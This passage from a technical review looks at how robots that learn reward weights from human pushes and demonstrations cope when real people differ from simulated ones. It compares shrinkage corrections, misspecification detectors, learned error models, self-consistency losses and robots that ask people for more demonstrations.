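Applying half the correction brings three quarters of the benefit and almost none of the damage. This happens because the error changes slowly near its minimum, so the last part of the correction helps the training population only a little but still pulls everyone else towards that population's average. A designer who isn't sure of the prior should probably use a smaller λ than the one that works best in simulation.

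### Clumsier or more varied simulated people

A designer who expects people to behave more noisily might train the rule on noisier behavior. If the training noise has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, the best rule in the one-weight example becomes 0.5u. The table compares this rule with the original and with one trained on a prior twice as wide.

| Training population | Learned rule | Error, original people | Error, noise doubled | Error, prior mean moved to 2 |
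|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8u | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Noise doubled | 0.5u | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.31 |
| Prior twice as wide | 0.94u | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.24 |

Training on noisier people helps with noisier people because the rule gives less weight to the push and more to the prior. But when people want something unexpected, its error is more than three times that of the original rule. Training with a wider prior nearly removes the added error from prior shift but makes the rule more sensitive to noise. A designer who doubles both the noise and the width of the prior to guard against both problems ends up with the original rule, 0.8u.

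Changing the shape of the prior protects against unexpected weights with less loss of accuracy for typical people than widening it does. In the two-peaked example, suppose that 80% of the simulated people still have a weight of −1 or +1 and the other 20% have weights spread evenly between −4 and 4. For somebody at one of the peaks, the average squared error rises only from 0.07 to 0.09. For somebody with a weight of 3, it falls from 4.00 to about 0.3, and a perfect push gives an estimate of 2.96 instead of 1.00. A person at either peak is so unlikely to push that hard that the rule no longer attributes the excess to noise. The change does little for somebody with a weight of 0.3, whose perfect push gives an estimate of 0.75 instead of 0.83, because that push could easily come from a person at the +1 peak with ordinary noise.

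There is less experimental evidence. VT-Collab's test with a uniform training prior didn't include a copy trained on the two-peaked prior, so it can't show how much the wider prior hurts performance. He and colleagues came closer to testing varied human models when they trained their scratching robot further on the failures they had found. But that robot learned how to act, not how to estimate reward weights, so its improvement may not carry over to a rule like StROL's.

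### Noticing unfamiliar people

Instead of preparing for every kind of person, a designer can have the robot check whether its current data look like its training data. Schmitt and colleagues built such a check for networks that first compress a dataset into a few summary numbers:

1. During training, an extra term in the loss makes the summaries of simulated datasets follow a standard normal distribution.
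2. After training, the program computes summaries for many new simulated datasets and for the real ones.
3. It measures the distance between the two sets of summaries, using maximum mean discrepancy.
4. To set the alarm level, it repeats the comparison with simulated datasets in place of the real ones and finds the distance that only, say, 5% of these comparisons exceed.

The test doesn't require knowing the true parameters behind the real data. In a model of tumour growth, it almost always flagged a problem when three quarters of the cells were exposed to a kind of cell death that the simulator left out.

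The test can detect a change only if the summaries keep information about it. When inferring two means, a network with two summary numbers detected every change in the prior but missed changes in the noise. A network with four detected both, but changes in the noise harmed its estimates more. Schmitt and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off, because summaries that are unaffected by a change can't reveal it but also keep it from affecting the estimate.

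The test also has little power when there are few real datasets, though five were enough for a model of Covid-19 outbreaks. For a robot, it matters whether the extra data come from the same person. The next table gives the chance that a simple test detects a change in the one-weight example, if the test raises a false alarm in 5% of checks on people like those in training. The test uses the average push to detect the moved prior and the spread of the pushes to detect the change in noise.

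| Change | One push | Five pushes from one person | One push from each of five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior mean moved to 2 | 43% | 50% | 98% |
| Noise doubled | 12% | 67% | 23% |

A robot can estimate how noisy a person's pushes are by comparing several of them. Those pushes provide little evidence about whether the prior is wrong, because even under a correct prior, some people will have unusual preferences. Checking the prior requires data from many users. Even then, the robot can't detect a shifted prior if an opposite bias offsets it so that the pushes look exactly as they did in training.

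The right response to an alarm depends on what has changed. Falling back on the gradient rule cuts the error from 0.36 to 0.25 if the prior has moved, but raises it from 0.68 to 1.00 if the noise has doubled. MOF instead drops any action that fits none of the robot's features, but a person with an unexpected preference may still push in a direction that fits them, and MOF wouldn't drop that action.

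### Learning an error model from real data

If the robot has many recordings of real behaviour, it may be able to correct its simulator without knowing anyone's preferences. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* treats the data as the simulator's output plus random error. It trains one network to imitate the simulator, then adjusts the size and shape of the error, together with the network that infers the parameters, to make the real observations as probable as possible under this model. Finally, it trains the inference network further on simulations with this error added.

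The experiments used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabelled observations per task. The table compares a standard network with a version of the method in which the error can vary with the parameters. Calibration is zero if the network's uncertainty estimates are right on average, and negative if the network is overconfident.

| Task | What the simulator got wrong | Calibration, standard | Calibration, error model | Estimation error, standard | Estimation error, error model |
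|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Cells missing from tumour cores | −0.44 | 0.00 | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| Epidemic | Late reporting at weekends | −0.45 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Pendulum | Noise of 20% instead of 5% | −0.45 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Stars | A different population of stars | −0.29 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 1.59 |

The method removed most of the overconfidence, but it clearly improved the estimates only for the epidemic. For the pendulum, where the noise was higher than expected, the estimates got worse. A rule like StROL's returns a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty, so it would gain less from the method than the calibration figures suggest.

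None of the four tasks involves human actions, and people's preferences raise a difficulty that the one-weight example shows. Suppose the robot has unlimited unlabelled pushes and attributes any extra spread to random error that has mean zero and is the same size for everyone.

| New people | Error, no repair | Error, with a learned error model | Error, retrained on the new people |
|---|---|---|---|
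| Noise doubled | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bias of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Prior mean moved to 2 | 0.36 | 3.29 | 0.20 |

The repair works perfectly for extra noise, barely helps with a bias, and fails badly under prior shift. Under prior shift, the pushes are larger than expected because people want more distance, but the error model counts the excess as clumsiness. The robot then ignores most of what people do, and its rule becomes 0.19u.

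The experiment with stars seems to contradict this, since the method coped well with prior shift there. However, the real stars belonged to a group that was sparse in the training simulations, so the standard network's poor results were partly due to network error, which further training can reduce. The paper cautions that unlabelled data can't determine how to explain a gap, so the designer's choice of error model has to. It suggests other forms of error, including a constant offset, which could represent a person's bias. But an offset of 2 would explain people's pushes equally well whether they had a bias of 2 or a prior mean of 2.

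The method also needs a fair amount of data. It was stable with more than 100 observations but poorly calibrated with very few. A robot would therefore have to collect pushes from many users before correcting its simulator, and the first users would not benefit from the correction.

### Checking the network against Bayes' rule

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, use unlabelled data to remove network error without changing the assumed model. Bayes' rule implies that for a push u,

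p(u) = p(u | θ) p(θ) / p(θ | u)

The left side doesn't contain θ, so the right side must be the same for every θ. If the right side varies when a network's approximate posterior replaces p(θ | u), the approximation is wrong. The method computes the logarithm of the right side for several values of θ and adds its variance to the training loss. This needs only u, so the method can use real data whose true parameters are unknown.

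In the earlier case of a push of 5, the exact posterior is normal with mean 4 and variance 0.2. If a network gives the correct variance but a mean of 2.7, the right side is about 4,700 times larger at θ = 4 than at θ = 2.7. The extra loss penalizes this difference, even though the training simulations contained hardly any pushes of that size.

In a problem with ten unknown means, a standard network failed once the data lay about two prior standard deviations from the training average. With the extra loss, the network stayed close to the exact answer well beyond that point, and just four unlabelled observations clearly improved its estimates. Mishra and colleagues also fitted a model of air passenger numbers from 15 European countries to the United States. After the network used unlabelled data from eight countries, its estimates agreed closely with those of a standard sampling method for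 all but one country. Their other tests used simulated neurons and blurred images of digits, so this method, too, has not been tested on human actions.

The method makes the network's answers agree with its assumed model, even if that model is wrong. In the one-weight example, a perfect self-consistency loss would lead to the rule 0.8u for every push and leave the errors for new people in the tables above unchanged. This may be why the paper on learned error models found a version of the method overconfident in all four of its tasks, with calibration between −0.41 and −0.49. That version also had to learn the simulator's probabilities from samples, and Mishra and colleagues found smaller gains when they did the same.

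StROL simulates people with a simple formula for p(u | θ), which suits this method. But its network returns a single estimate of θ, and the check requires a probability for each θ. A designer would have to replace the network with one that returns a distribution, which would also give the robot a measure of confidence in its estimate.

### Judging the teacher during use

The robot can also adapt to one person while that person is teaching it. Mehta and colleagues propose, but don't test, setting λ automatically by using Bayesian inference to estimate how close to optimal the person's actions are. The robot would then rely more on the hand-written rule for a good teacher and more on the correction for a poor one.

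This could work for noise. Five pushes from one person are often enough to tell a shaky hand from a steady one. A steady person with an unusual preference would then get a rule that doesn't pull the robot's estimate of that preference back towards the prior. The robot would have to remember earlier pushes, which StROL currently doesn't do.

A consistent bias would mislead a robot that judges people's skill by how steady their pushes are, because someone who lifts the cup by the same amount every time seems skilled. Suppose a group of people have a bias of 0.5 and no noise. The learned rule 0.8u has an error of 0.20 for them, but a robot that switched to the gradient rule would have an error of 0.25. To do better, the robot needs information besides the pushes.

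### Asking for another demonstration

One way to get that information is to ask. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a robot that learns from demonstrations, in which people may neglect something they care about. A person carrying coffee might concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to stay clear of a laptop. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own rationality coefficient, so that the probability of a path τ is proportional to

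exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects behaviour, so a person who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) acts the same as one who isn't paying attention to it (βᵢ = 0).

The robot looks for features that vary a lot between one person's demonstrations, compared with the variance for simulated people who attend to every possible combination of features. It then names the most likely neglected features, for instance by saying it's unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. When it combines the two sets, it gives the new demonstrations a high β for the named features and a low β for the rest, and does the reverse for the old ones.

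In simulation, a person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, followed by up to five more. Asking about the features the method picked recovered the reward better than asking about random ones. The gain depended on the feature. When the person neglected height above the table, the robot did well from the start, because paths that were good on the other three features also tended to stay low.

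Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. In one condition the robot only asked for demonstrations, in another it first showed what it would do, and in the third it named the feature it was unsure about. It always named the right feature, so the study doesn't test how well the robot finds neglected features in real people's demonstrations.

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in normalized reward |
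|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its planned motion | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than both alternatives, though the changes were small on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the gain came from the weighting. When Merker and colleagues weighted all the demonstrations equally, the third condition scored −0.017, no better than the others. When they applied the weighting in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But only a robot that has named a feature has good reason to assume the person was paying attention to it. People who saw only the planned motion often misidentified the feature that needed correcting.

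Asking the person addresses an ambiguity that retraining couldn't remove, but the robot's decision to ask still depends on simulated people. If someone lifts by about the same amount in every demonstration, the robot would conclude that they were attending to height and wouldn't ask about it. A clumsy person's demonstrations might vary in every feature. In the simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model also removed every feature that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary, such as the distance to a fork. This saves people from pointless questions, but the robot would never ask about the fork, even if someone had an unusual concern about it.

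*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) uses a different measure to choose a robot's questions. The robot learns which side effects to avoid, such as breaking a vase. It asks most often about the kinds of situation in which people's earlier answers contradicted its predictions, so it can discover a mistaken assumption without a simulated example of it. It also chooses the form of the question, such as a request for approval or a correction, according to how much it expects to learn, how much effort answering takes and how likely the person is to answer. The method has been tested only in simulation, assuming that every answer is accurate. With real people, the robot would again need a model of how their answers go wrong.
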